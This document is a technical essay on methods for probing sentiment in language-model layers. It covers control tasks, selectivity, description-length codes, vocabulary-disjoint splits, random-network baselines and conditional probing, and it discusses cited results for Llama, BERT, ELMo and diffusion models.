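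The curves show how the readout affects where the peak falls. In the table below, "pooled" means the best result from any readout except the last token, and the layer numbers follow the paper's numbering.

| Model | Reviews | Best pooled accuracy (layer) | Best last-token accuracy (layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | SST-2 | 94.5% (10) | 93.5% (8) |
| | IMDb | 94.0% (8) | 90.1% (8) |
| | Rotten Tomatoes | 89.4% (8) | 87.9% (8) |
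| Llama 3.2 3B | SST-2 | 95.9% (5) | 95.2% (13) |
| | IMDb | 95.2% (4) | 91.8% (13) |
| | Rotten Tomatoes | 90.9% (3) | 89.5% (13) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SST-2 | 96.0% (3) | 95.3% (14) |
| | IMDb | 95.8% (4) | 92.7% (11) |
| | Rotten Tomatoes | 92.0% (9 and 14) | 91.8% (14) |

In the 3B and 8B models, the pooled probes mostly peak at layers 3 to 5 and the last-token probes at layers 11 to 14. This is consistent with attention taking several more layers to carry word-level polarity to the last token. The last-token probes also trail the pooled probes by the most on IMDb, which has the longest reviews.

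The exact positions of the peaks mean little, though. For the 8B model on SST-2, the best pooled probe scored 96.05% at layer 3 and the runner-up 95.99% at layer 14, a difference of one review in a test set of 1,821. The last-token peak is no more stable, since the *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* poster places it at layer 20 for the same model and dataset. When a curve is this flat, reporting the range of layers within the margin of error is more informative than reporting one best layer.

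The best accuracies are probably a little too high as well, because the table ranks many combinations by test accuracy. The study tried twelve classifiers and six readouts, which makes up to 2,304 combinations for a model with 32 blocks. Some entries also use different types of classifier, so not all of the differences in accuracy come from the layer or the readout.

### A ratio for comparing models

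A layer-0 accuracy of 81% looks modest next to a best accuracy of 98%, but not next to 83%. One way to put the two numbers together is the ratio

R = (A₀ − c) / (A* − c)

where A₀ is the accuracy at layer 0, A* is the accuracy at the best layer and c is chance. It is 0 if the layer-0 probe only guesses and 1 if no later layer does better. For MDLM, it is (80.9 − 50) / (84.7 − 50) = 0.89.

The table below also gives the net percentage of layer-0 errors that disappear at the best layer. The figures for the four diffusion models use the accuracies that Zhou and colleagues report for "layer 0".

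| Model and texts | R | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, templates | 1.00 | No errors at layer 0 |
| SEDD, IMDb | 0.95 | 9% |
| MDLM, IMDb | 0.89 | 20% |
| Dream, IMDb | 0.80 | 84% |
| LLaDA, IMDb | 0.76 | 86% |

The second column shows that Dream's later layers remove most of the errors that remain at layer 0. This has little effect on R because the layer-0 probe was already far above chance, which is one reason not to read R = 0.80 as "80% of Dream's sentiment processing is in the embeddings". SEDD has a higher ratio than Dream, even though its layer-0 accuracy is seven points lower, because its later layers add so little.

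The accuracy at a later layer also can't be split into a part that comes from the embeddings and a part that later layers add. Suppose probes on two models both score 80% at layer 0 and 95% at layer 15. The first model's later layers keep the word scores and correct some of the errors by accounting for negation, while the second model's later layers overwrite the word scores and recompute sentiment from context. R is 0.67 for both, although the embedding's polarity is still present at layer 15 only in the first model.

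The gain above layer 0 isn't necessarily composed sentiment either. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) used linear probes to recover the input token from the vector at its position. Accuracy was very high in the earliest layers, fell, partly recovered in later layers, and fell again near the end. A sentiment probe on a late layer could therefore still rely on individual words. It might do better than the layer-0 probe only because the layers have joined the fragments of a split word or resolved which sense of "flat" the text uses.

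The ratio R depends on the texts and the readout as much as on the model. For Gemma 3 1B, R was 1 on Leung's plain adjectives and 0 on a second set of prompts that combined adjectives with negation. Zhang and Zhong's last-token readout would make R practically 0 for any task in which all prompts end with the same token. Ratios are comparable only between models tested on the same texts with the same readout, and they should be reported with the two accuracies.

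A layer where probes are more accurate does not necessarily have more influence on the output. Zhou and colleagues also steered MDLM by shifting its internal state along sentiment features while it generated text. Steering at layers 5 to 7 changed the share of positive texts by up to 74.2 percentage points, compared with 59.8 at layers 9 to 11, where the probes were slightly more accurate. In SEDD, which has the same architecture but a different training objective, the later layers were better for both steering and probing, and R could not have been used to predict either model's pattern.

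## Ruling out memorised words and overly flexible probes

A probe can score well even if the vectors don't represent sentiment in a general way. If "wonderful" occurs in both the training and the test texts, the probe may only have learned that this one token goes with the label "positive". A flexible enough probe could learn a random label for it just as easily. The usual checks are to change the labels or the words and see whether the probe still does well.

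### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every distinct word a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. In a *control task* of this kind for sentiment, coin flips might make "wonderful" and "terrible" negative and "dull" positive. The words' meanings don't predict these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and remember its label. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two accuracies:

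selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels

Hewitt and Liang tested this on part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags. They used vectors from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers on top of its word vectors.

| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
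| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a large hidden layer raised the probe's score by 0.1 points on the real labels and by more than 21 on the random ones, so almost all of the extra flexibility went into memorising. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help.

Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random labels right. A linear probe can fit almost any labels on a short list of adjectives, so if the same adjectives appear in training and test, control accuracy will be close to 100% and selectivity close to zero. The experiment then can't distinguish polarity in the embeddings from memorised labels, so the low selectivity would not show that the embeddings lack polarity.

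Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that a control task is trivial because the ideal solution doesn't need any vectors. It looks up the label a word had in training and guesses the most common label for new words. They also ask why a probe should lose credit for memorising, since learning words is part of learning a language. This is a good argument against choosing probes by selectivity alone, but someone who claims that an embedding table groups positive words together still needs to rule out a lookup.

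Control accuracy depends on the vectors as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that uses prompts instead of a separate classifier. The method reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By selectivity it would have been the worst of the methods compared, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for a control score, because vectors that make a word easy to identify also make its random label easy to learn.

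Between ELMo's first and second layers, the linear probe's accuracy on real labels fell from 97.2% to 96.6%, but selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4 because control accuracy fell by six points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer. Selectivity may therefore rise with depth because word identity becomes harder to read, even if the property of interest becomes no easier to read, so it helps to plot both accuracies and not just their difference.

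### Random labels for texts

Many researchers now use "control task" more loosely. Barez and colleagues describe it as assigning random labels to inputs, without requiring a word to have the same label each time it appears. Leung retrained the probe on permuted labels and called the resulting difference selectivity, citing Hewitt and Liang.

Unlike a control task, shuffling labels across prompts can't show whether a probe is too flexible or has memorised words. Suppose "wonderful" occurs in eight training prompts. A control task gives all eight the same random label, so a probe that memorises it will also be right about "wonderful" in the test set. Shuffling labels instead makes about four of the prompts positive and four negative, so memorising them doesn't help on new prompts. On average, any probe trained on shuffled labels scores about 50% on a balanced test set, even a huge network that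 has memorised every training text.

Shuffled labels are still useful for finding mistakes in the set-up and for measuring how far accuracy can stray from 50% by luck. To measure the effect of luck, the researcher should repeat the shuffle many times and compare the real accuracy with the whole spread of shuffled accuracies.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts both kinds of control to a different confound. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's chain of thought will work when patched into another run. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so the control probe can learn only that early positions do better. Selectivity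 against the second control was positive for all 50 probes at the paper's main layers. It averaged 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, measured in AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure.

A sentiment version of the second control would shuffle labels only among texts that contain the same sentiment word. In Leung's first experiment, the adjective alone determines each prompt's label, so this shuffle would change nothing and selectivity would be exactly zero.

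### How much data the probe needs

Accuracy also doesn't show how hard a task was to learn. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this as the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so a label the probe predicts confidently and correctly takes almost none.

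In their *online code*, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block goes without a probe, at log₂ K bits per label for K classes. After each block, sender and receiver train the same probe on all labels so far and use it to encode the next block. If the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their vectors)

where i runs from 1 to S − 1 and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples.

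Here is an invented example with 16 prompts and two classes. The probabilities are those the probe gives to each correct label.

| Prompts | Real labels: probability | Bits | Control labels: probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | No probe yet | 4.0 | No probe yet | 4.0 |
| 5–8 | 0.80 | 1.3 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 9–16 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 5.9 |
| Total | | 5.9 | | 13.9 |

Without a probe, encoding the labels would take 16 bits. The probes trained on real and random labels might both be perfect once they had seen every word, but the real labels follow a pattern that a probe can learn from a few examples, while the random ones have to be learned word by word.

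Voita and Titov found that accuracy can mislead at ELMo's layer 0. A probe with two hidden layers got 93.7% on real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% on random control tags, a selectivity of −2.6. This is probably because the real tag of a word like "love" depends on its context, which layer 0 doesn't contain, whereas its control tag never changes. The online code was still much shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the control tags. Across ten probe settings at this layer, they judged accuracy to be wrong in eight and code length in none.

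They also tried a *variational code*, which includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. The code took 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the control. The method also prunes hidden units that the probe doesn't need. The probe for real tags kept 33 and 49 units in its two hidden layers, and the control probe kept 214 and 137.

The online code is easier to use because it works with an ordinary probe, but it penalises overconfidence. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.01, that label adds 6.6 bits to the code length, compared with 1 bit for a coin flip. The block sizes also need to suit the size of the dataset. Voita and Titov's first block was 0.1% of their data, which would be less than one of Leung's 144 training prompts.

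### Keeping test words out of training

A more direct way to stop a probe from relying on memorised words is to test it on words that were not in its training set. *Antonym vs Synonym Distinction using InterlaCed Encoder NETworks (ICE-NET)* (2024) uses such a split for word pairs and describes it as generally much tougher than a random one. In sentiment experiments, Leung used a *vocabulary-disjoint split*, in which no sentiment word in the test set appears in the training set.

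This makes Hewitt and Liang's control task redundant. The training data doesn't include the test words' random labels, so any probe's control accuracy is at chance, and selectivity is just its accuracy on the sentiment task minus chance.

What the split does not remove is similarity between words. Leung points out that "glorious" and "wonderful" are different tokens but neighbours in the embedding space. The mathematics of logistic regression shows how a probe benefits from this. With a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² on the weights, the trained probe satisfies

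w = (1/λ) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for a positive training example and 0 for a negative one, and pᵢ is the probability of "positive" that the trained probe gives it. The score of a new word with vector x, leaving out the constant b, is therefore

w·x = (1/λ) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(xᵢ·x)

Positive examples raise the score in proportion to their dot product with the new word, and negative examples lower it. "Glorious" scores high if it is more similar to "wonderful" and "superb" than to "terrible" and "awful". Anything "glorious" shares equally with all the examples cancels out, because the factors (yᵢ − pᵢ) sum to zero when the constant b is not penalised.

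Splitting training and test words by spelling is too weak. The forms "wonderful", "Wonderful" and "wonderfully" can have separate tokens with similar vectors, so they belong in the same set. Two words that the tokeniser breaks up may also share a fragment. In natural reviews, the researcher can only separate the words on a chosen list, so a word like "refund" may stay in both sets and help the probe predict the label.

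### Keeping similar words apart

Ciani, Schweiger and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study on Affective Cues in Text Embeddings*, tried to remove the neighbours as well. They used two lists of words with emotion ratings and measured how closely the words were related in WordNet, a lexical database that arranges many concepts in a hierarchy. Their measure, Wu–Palmer similarity, is

sim(a, b) = 2 × depth(c) / (depth(a) + depth(b))

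where c is the deepest concept above both a and b. They linked words whose similarity exceeded a threshold, found clusters of linked words with an algorithm called Leiden, and assigned each whole cluster to one side of the split. The aim was to keep related words such as "calm", "chill" and "peaceful" together.

For comparison, they used a split that kept words together only if they shared a stem, and they did not report an ordinary random split. On the larger list, small neural networks predicted ratings of pleasantness, arousal and dominance from the final vectors of twelve text encoders. The same question about neighbours applies to these vectors, although they are not token embeddings.

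| Encoder | R², same-stem split | R², neighbour-aware split | Squared error, same-stem | Squared error, neighbour-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linq-Embed-Mistral | 0.703 | 0.667 | 0.065 | 0.061 |
| OpenAI Text Embedding v3 Large | 0.682 | 0.659 | 0.070 | 0.062 |

R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions account for, fell by 0.02 to 0.04 under the stricter, neighbour-aware split, but this drop is poor evidence about the effect of removing neighbours. The average squared error fell too, so the predictions were slightly closer to the ratings. R² is one minus the error divided by the variation in the test ratings, and the figures imply that this variation was smaller in the stricter split's test set (about 0.18 compared with 0.22). The stricter split also dropped words that WordNet doesn't cover.

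The results for k-nearest neighbours are more informative, because this method predicts a word's rating from the most similar training words and should lose the most accuracy when they are removed. In cross-validation on the same list, its R² differed between the two splits by at most 0.013 across the twelve encoders, and for three it was higher under the stricter split. The WordNet clusters probably left many close neighbours in the training set. One possible reason is that WordNet's hierarchy covers nouns and verbs but not adjectives, so Wu–Palmer similarity may fail to link "glorious" with "wonderful".

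For a layer-0 probe, it makes more sense to measure similarity in the embedding table. The researcher can find each test word's highest cosine similarity to any training word and plot accuracy against it. If accuracy stays high for test words with no close neighbour in the training set, the probe has found a direction that extends beyond near-synonyms. No split between training and test words can be perfectly clean, though, because shared polarity is a kind of similarity, and removing all similarity would also remove what the probe is supposed to detect.

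### Word identity or learned similarity

A probe's layer-0 score can come from recognising particular words or from using what the language model's training stored in the embeddings about how words relate. To separate these, the researcher runs the same probe on trained and random embeddings, each time with sentiment words shared between the probe's training and test sets and again with none shared.

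In the random version, every token gets its own fixed random vector, with the same length as its trained one. These vectors still reveal which word occurred. In 768 dimensions, however, the cosine similarity of two random vectors is typically only about 1/√768, or 0.04. In the formula for w·x, a word from the training set has a large dot product with its own earlier occurrences, while a new word has almost none with anything. The expected results for a balanced test set are:

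| | Shared sentiment words | Disjoint sentiment words |
|---|---|---|
| Random embeddings | High, from word identity | Chance |
| Trained embeddings | High, from word identity, learned similarity or both | Above chance only through learned similarity |

Leung's perfect score at layer 0 belongs in the bottom right cell. The other cells are predictions for that experiment, not measurements.

The top right cell checks the experiment for leaks. If random embeddings beat chance there over many random draws, the probe is predicting the label from something other than the listed sentiment words, such as text length, a template that occurs more often in one class, a shared word fragment or a sentiment word missing from the list. The bottom right cell then has the same leak, so its score overstates the effect of learned similarity.

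Only the disjoint column isolates learned similarity. Subtracting one cell from another doesn't split the accuracy into two shares, because with a small shared vocabulary both kinds of embedding may score 100%. The difference would then be zero even if the trained table separates polarity perfectly.

Pimentel and colleagues ran a related comparison for part-of-speech tagging, without a disjoint split. In English, the uncertainty about a word's tag was 3.61 bits. A probe given only the word's identity left 0.64 bits, and one given fastText vectors, fixed word vectors learned from text, left 0.39. Word identity therefore removed most of the uncertainty, and the learned vectors removed another 0.25 bits. In Tamil, with 6,329 training tokens instead of 203,762, the gap between the two probes was 1.10 bits, presumably because many more of the test words were new. FastText also uses word fragments,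 so part of the gap may come from endings that indicate the part of speech.

### A real signal that the layers did not build

In Leung's first experiment, selectivity peaked at 0.73, at layer 3. Leung plots selectivity for every layer but doesn't give the number for layer 0. Accuracy at layer 0 was 1.000 and selectivity was at most 0.73, so control accuracy there was at least 0.27.

The peak selectivity of 0.73 at layer 3 is odd because it implies a control accuracy of at most 0.27, or about 13 of 48 prompts, when shuffled labels should give about 24. If the prompts were independent, guessing would score that low only about once in a thousand tries. But they are not independent, and polarity is probably the strongest difference between them. If a shuffle gives slightly more of the training prompts wrong labels than right ones, the probe may learn the polarity direction backwards and get most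 of the real test labels wrong. Control accuracy should be near 0.5 when averaged over many shuffles, which would cap selectivity at about 0.5, so the 0.73 is not evidence of an especially strong signal.

Even a selectivity of 0.5 would support Leung's conclusion that the signal is real, since a probe trained on the true labels classifies new adjectives correctly and one trained on shuffled labels does not. But it would not show that the model's layers produced the signal. Deleting all 26 blocks of Gemma 3 1B and keeping only the embedding table would not change the layer-0 probe's accuracy, selectivity or description length.

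## Measuring what the layers add to the embeddings

A probe on a later layer may only be picking up polarity that was already in the embedding table. To show that the layers add something, a researcher needs a baseline that uses the words but not the trained layers. Several baselines do this, and they differ in how much of the trained model they keep.

### What each baseline keeps

A *bag-of-words classifier* leaves out the language model altogether and learns from word counts alone, as *From Encoding to Generation* did for emotion. A common version, TF-IDF, first multiplies each count by

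log(N / N_v)

where N is the number of training texts and N_v is the number that contain word v. "The" then counts for almost nothing and "dreary" for a lot. The classifier sees the same texts, labels and split as the probe, but nothing that the model learned from other text. Adding pairs of neighbouring words, such as "not wonderful", makes it a stronger baseline, although it then uses some word order.

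The *layer-0 probe* keeps the trained embeddings, the tokeniser and the pooling method, and removes only the blocks. The *gain over layer 0* is a later layer's score minus the layer-0 probe's score. The layer-0 probe is usually the closest comparison, but with thousands of training texts, a bag-of-words classifier may score higher because it can weight every word independently, so a later layer should beat both.

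A *static-vector baseline* uses word vectors from another source. *On the Hierarchical Information in a Single Contextualised Word Representation* (Slack, Hardey and Al Moubayed, 2020) compared BERT with GloVe, a set of fixed 300-dimensional word vectors. It used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which labels the sentiment of every phrase in each film-review sentence on a five-point scale. A linear classifier used one word's vector to predict the sentiment of that word, of the phrases around it, or of the whole sentence.

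| What the classifier predicts | GloVe | BERT layer 0 | Best later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word itself | 90.27% | 92.82% | 92.84% (layer 1) |
| Smallest phrase around it | 60.28% | 60.10% | 63.35% (layer 9) |
| Next larger phrase | 47.53% | 47.49% | 53.94% (layer 9) |
| Next larger again | 39.96% | 39.94% | 48.42% (layer 10) |
| Whole sentence | 28.81% | 32.26% | 42.16% (layer 12) |

The gain over layer 0 grows from almost nothing for the word itself to about 10 points for the sentence, as expected if attention brings in context. Part of the gain in the middle rows may come from detecting sentence structure rather than sentiment, because the classifier had to answer "None" when a word had no larger phrase of the required size.

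GloVe and layer 0 are within 0.2 points for the three phrase sizes but 3.5 points apart for whole sentences, even though neither vector contains information about neighbouring words. BERT's layer 0 has more dimensions and includes a position vector, and either could explain the difference. Because an outside set of word vectors differs from layer 0 in several ways at once, it is useful as a second check but a poor substitute for layer 0.

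A probe on a later layer might beat one on layer 0 even if training taught the blocks nothing about sentiment, because an untrained block also mixes positions and applies a non-linear function. In "not terrible", random attention weights put some of "not" into the vector at "terrible", and random MLP units may respond to the mixture differently from how they respond to either word. A linear probe might be able to use that difference. The *random-block null* measures how much this untrained processing helps. It keeps the trained embeddings and the architecture, replaces the attention and MLP weights with random ones, and fits the same probe at the same layer. A write-up should state whether the normalisation parameters kept their trained values and how the researcher drew the random weights, because the scale of those weights determines how strongly the blocks alter the residual stream.

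A *fully random network* has a random embedding table as well. A probe on it can still beat guessing by memorising which tokens go with which label.

| Baseline | What it keeps | What it lacks | What a later layer shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | Texts, labels and split | The whole model | The probe uses more than word counts from the training texts |
| Static vectors | Word similarity learned from other text | The model's own embeddings and blocks | The probe uses more than general word similarity |
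| Layer-0 probe | Trained embeddings, tokeniser and pooling | All blocks | Sentiment is easier to read after the blocks have run |
| Random-block null | Trained embeddings and architecture | Trained block weights | Training the blocks helped |
| Fully random network | Tokeniser and architecture | All trained weights | Training helped somewhere, perhaps only in the embedding table |

Methods other than probing can give misleading results on random networks. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* examined sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors into components that people can try to interpret. Across many sizes of Pythia and several ways of randomising the weights, autoencoders for random models often had quality scores similar to those for trained models.

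### Testing against 100 random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, first posted in December 2025, opens with a demonstration in which a simple probe on a BERT model with random weights classified 300 IMDb sentences better than chance. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had not corrected for the number of regions they tested.

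The paper's remedy is to compare the trained model with many random ones. Let T_obs be the probe's accuracy at one layer of the trained model, and T_b its accuracy at the same layer of the b-th random model. With B random models, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random models with T_b ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1)

Suppose the trained layer scores 80% and 3 of 100 random models score at least as high. Then p = 4/101, or about 0.040. If no random model scores that high, p = 1/101, or about 0.0099, which is the smallest value possible with 100 random models. With 20, the smallest is 1/21, or about 0.048. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level, however many random models are used.

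This formula gives a p-value for one layer, but BERT-base has 13 readout points. A Bonferroni correction, the simplest adjustment for multiple tests, would require p ≤ 0.05/13, or about 0.0038, at each layer. Reaching that threshold takes at least 259 random models, so 100 are too few however well the trained model performs. The p-value also accounts only for variation from the random weights. All the models classify the same texts, so the uncertainty from the limited number of texts needs a separate interval.

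The choice of null matters too. The paper lists several others, including shuffled labels, partly trained checkpoints and random rotations of the vectors. Rotation doesn't work as a null for a linear probe, because the probe's weights can be rotated in the same way to give exactly the same predictions. At least with the usual penalty on squared weights, the rotated vectors would therefore always tie with the trained ones.

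#### Sentiment in BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested sentiment probes on BERT-base with 1,000 IMDb sentences. It mean-pooled the vectors at each layer and fitted a linear probe with ten-fold cross-validation, then did the same for 100 random reinitialisations of the model. The trained model's probes beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but at no layer were they statistically distinguishable from the random models' probes. At a 5% threshold, this means at least five of the 100 random models matched or beat the trained one at each layer.

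The implications depend on whether the random models kept BERT's trained embeddings. The paper doesn't state this explicitly, but its wording suggests they did not. It describes the null as "random reinitializations of the model" and calls the network in its opening demonstration, which has the same set-up, "fully randomized". The only experiment for which it specifies that the embeddings stayed fixed is a later one on Pythia.

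If the embeddings were random, the experiment compared BERT with fully random networks and detected no benefit from BERT's training, including the polarity stored in its embedding table. In that case, the result does not show that BERT's sentiment comes from its embeddings, because the trained embeddings did not beat random ones either.

If the random models kept the trained embeddings, the result would mean that BERT's blocks added nothing detectable to those embeddings. Layer 0 would also have been identical in all 101 models, so p would equal 1 there by construction.

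The first reading is much more likely. Training and test sentences came from the same pool of reviews and shared most of their vocabulary, so a probe on random vectors could reach some accuracy from word identity alone. That left less for BERT's training to add, which helps explain the result.

Although the difference was not significant, the trained model's advantage over the random ones showed a clear upward trend in the later layers, so BERT's blocks may have added something that this test was too weak to confirm. A random network also probably could not match the 98% that Zhou and colleagues report for IMDb reviews in the much larger Dream and LLaDA, because word counts alone are unlikely to reach that figure.

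#### Parts of speech and places

The paper's part-of-speech tagging experiment used the same test, with 500 sentences from the CoNLL-2003 corpus and again 100 random reinitialisations. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, and only those layers were significantly better than the random models. The effect sizes were much smaller than those measured against a baseline that always guesses the most common tag.

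The revised paper warns against concluding that the other layers contain no part-of-speech information, because much of it is already linearly readable from the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. This is equally true of trained and random embeddings, since a word like "the" nearly always has the same tag and a probe only has to recognise the word. The remark therefore doesn't show whether the null kept the trained embeddings. The paper adds that a useful contrast would be a task whose answer a linear probe cannot read from the tokens.

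The third experiment has the clearest description of what was held fixed. It used Pythia-160m and a dataset of place names, and fitted linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the average of the vectors for the tokens in its name. Its 100 null models had random blocks but kept the trained embeddings.

At layer 0, R² was about 0.45, so the embeddings alone accounted for nearly half of the variation in the coordinates. This was roughly 100 standard deviations better than guessing, perhaps partly because tokens such as "San" or "burg" narrow down where a place is likely to be. Passing the embeddings through random blocks lowered R² to about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained model's last layers were about 25 standard deviations above this random-block result.

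The paper concludes from this that the model learns to represent space beyond the geometry of its embeddings. The comparison with random blocks can't establish that by itself, because the random blocks had damaged the signal. A trained last layer with an R² of 0.42 would beat the random blocks' 0.38 but still be worse than the embeddings' 0.45. The trained layer has to exceed 0.45 to show that the layers improved on the embeddings. Similarly, a late layer might beat the random-block null on sentiment just by preserving word polarity.

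### Giving the probe both layers

Even a fair comparison with layer 0 can understate what a later layer adds, because layers also lose information and the difference in accuracy shows only the net effect. Slack and colleagues found that BERT's layer 12 was about 10 points better than layer 0 at predicting the sentence's sentiment but 4.5 points worse at predicting the individual word's sentiment.

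The net effect can be misleading, as an invented example shows. The example has 100 film remarks, half positive and half negative. Of these, 80 are plain ("The film was wonderful") and 20 are negated ("The film was not wonderful"). Suppose layer 0 contains only the adjective's polarity, b, which is +1 or −1. Suppose layer 15 contains only a number, r, which is the correct label (+1 or −1) for a negated remark and 0 for a plain one.

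| What the probe reads | Plain remarks correct | Negated remarks correct | Accuracy | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 0.72 bits |
| Layer 15 | 40 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 60% | 0.80 bits |
| Both | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 0 bits |

Layer 15 contains exactly what layer 0 lacks, although a probe on layer 15 alone scores 20 points lower than one on the embeddings. Subtracting the two scores would wrongly suggest that the blocks did nothing for sentiment. A linear probe that reads both layers can use the score b + 2r. This equals b for a plain remark, and for a negated one the 2r term outweighs the misleading adjective.

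Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, propose this joint probe as a general method. Write B for the baseline vector, here layer 0, and R for the later layer's vector. The usual comparison is

score(R) − score(B)

while *conditional probing* computes

score([B; R]) − score([B; 0])

where the square brackets mean joining two vectors end to end. The zeros only fill the space. Because the first probe already has the embeddings, R gets credit only for what it adds to them and loses nothing for what it has dropped. In the example the conditional gain is +20 points.

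The score can be accuracy, but Hewitt and colleagues prefer a measure in bits because it has a precise interpretation. They choose a family of probes V, for example all linear ones, and define the uncertainty about a label Y that remains after seeing R as

H_V(Y | R) = the lowest average of −log₂ p(correct label) that any probe in V can achieve

The *usable information* that R gives about Y is the reduction in this uncertainty, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R). The usable information beyond the baseline is

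I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

For the film remarks, that is 0.72 − 0 = 0.72 bits, out of a maximum of 1 bit for a balanced binary label. Subtracting the separate results would give 0.72 − 0.80 = −0.08 bits.

In theory, the conditional figure can't be negative, because a probe that reads both vectors can set the weights on R to zero. It also can't be lower than the figure from subtraction, because the probe can set the weights on B to zero instead.

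### What conditional probing found for sentiment

Hewitt and colleagues applied both methods to ELMo and to RoBERTa-base, a 12-block relative of BERT. They used linear probes throughout and, for sentiment, mean-pooled the vectors of SST-2 sentences. These are the results for ELMo's two layers above its word vectors, in bits:

| Property | Layer 1, subtraction | Layer 2, subtraction | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
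|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For part of speech, the drop from layer 1 to layer 2 shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, so about half of the apparent loss was information that the word vectors already provided. The effect was stronger in RoBERTa. Subtraction showed part-of-speech information fading in the later layers, but the information that faded was already available at layer 0, and the part that depended on context lasted much deeper. This also settles a question that Hewitt and Liang left open when they suggested that word identity becomes harder to read with depth.

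For sentiment, the method made almost no difference in either model. Giving the probe the embeddings again did not help, so a linear probe could apparently still read from the later layers whatever it could read from the embeddings. Simple subtraction would have been enough for mean-pooled sentiment in these two models. But the models date from 2018 and 2019, and the result may not hold for the last layers of a much deeper model that predicts the next token.

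For sentiment at layer 1, the conditional figure in the table (0.17) is lower than the one from subtraction (0.18), which is impossible in theory. Rounding can explain part of this, and so can overfitting, because the joint probe has twice as many weights to fit. Differences of 0.01 bits here are too small to interpret.

Overfitting is a bigger problem in small experiments. The zeros in [B; 0] have no effect on the predictions, so that probe is just the layer-0 probe, while the joint probe on GPT-2 small has 1,536 working weights. With 144 training prompts it could easily do worse on the test set even if the later layer contained something new. One solution is to replace the zeros with the same layer's vectors from a random-block null:

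score([B; R_trained]) − score([B; R_random])

Both probes then have the same number of working inputs, and the difference between their results shows how much the trained blocks add over random ones when both probes also get the embeddings. The researcher would average this difference over many random models. Scaling B and R to the same variance also helps, as it does when comparing separate layers.

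Neither version can show a gain in accuracy when the layer-0 probe makes no errors. On Leung's plain adjectives, the layer-0 probe classified every test prompt correctly, so the conditional gain in accuracy would be zero or negative at all 26 later readout points of Gemma 3 1B. The prompts would be responsible for this result, since even a model with excellent sentiment processing would get it.

### Whether a layer can add information at all

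Pimentel and colleagues make a more basic objection, which is that no layer can contain more information about a label than the sentence the model received. They mean *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another when there is no limit on how much work it takes to decode. A layer's vectors are a fixed function of the sentence, and the *data-processing inequality* states that applying a function can lose information but never add any:

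I(Y; sentence) ≥ I(Y; layer L)

If different sentences always produce different vectors, which Pimentel and colleagues consider a mild assumption, the layers also lose no information. Layer 0 and layer 26 would then contain the same amount of information about sentiment, and a plot of that information against depth would be flat. They conclude that probing representations for linguistic properties may not be well grounded, at least in this sense.

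The equality applies to the vectors at all positions taken together, though, and most sentiment probes use less than that. Mean pooling discards word order at layer 0, but later layers can give two orderings of the same words different averages. A mean-pooled probe at a later layer can therefore use information about word order that pooling removed from the layer-0 baseline. The inequality still holds because the sentence contained that information all along.

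Hewitt and colleagues answer the objection with the example of an encrypted document. The encrypted and readable versions have the same mutual information with the document's topic, because mutual information doesn't depend on how much computation it takes to recover the topic, even if that means breaking the code. By the same measure, a unique serial number for each sentence would be as informative as BERT's representation of it, though nobody would choose to train a classifier on serial numbers. Usable information does distinguish these cases, since decrypting a text lets a simple probe read its topic. On this view, a model's layers are useful because they make the information already in a sentence easier to extract, even though they add none.

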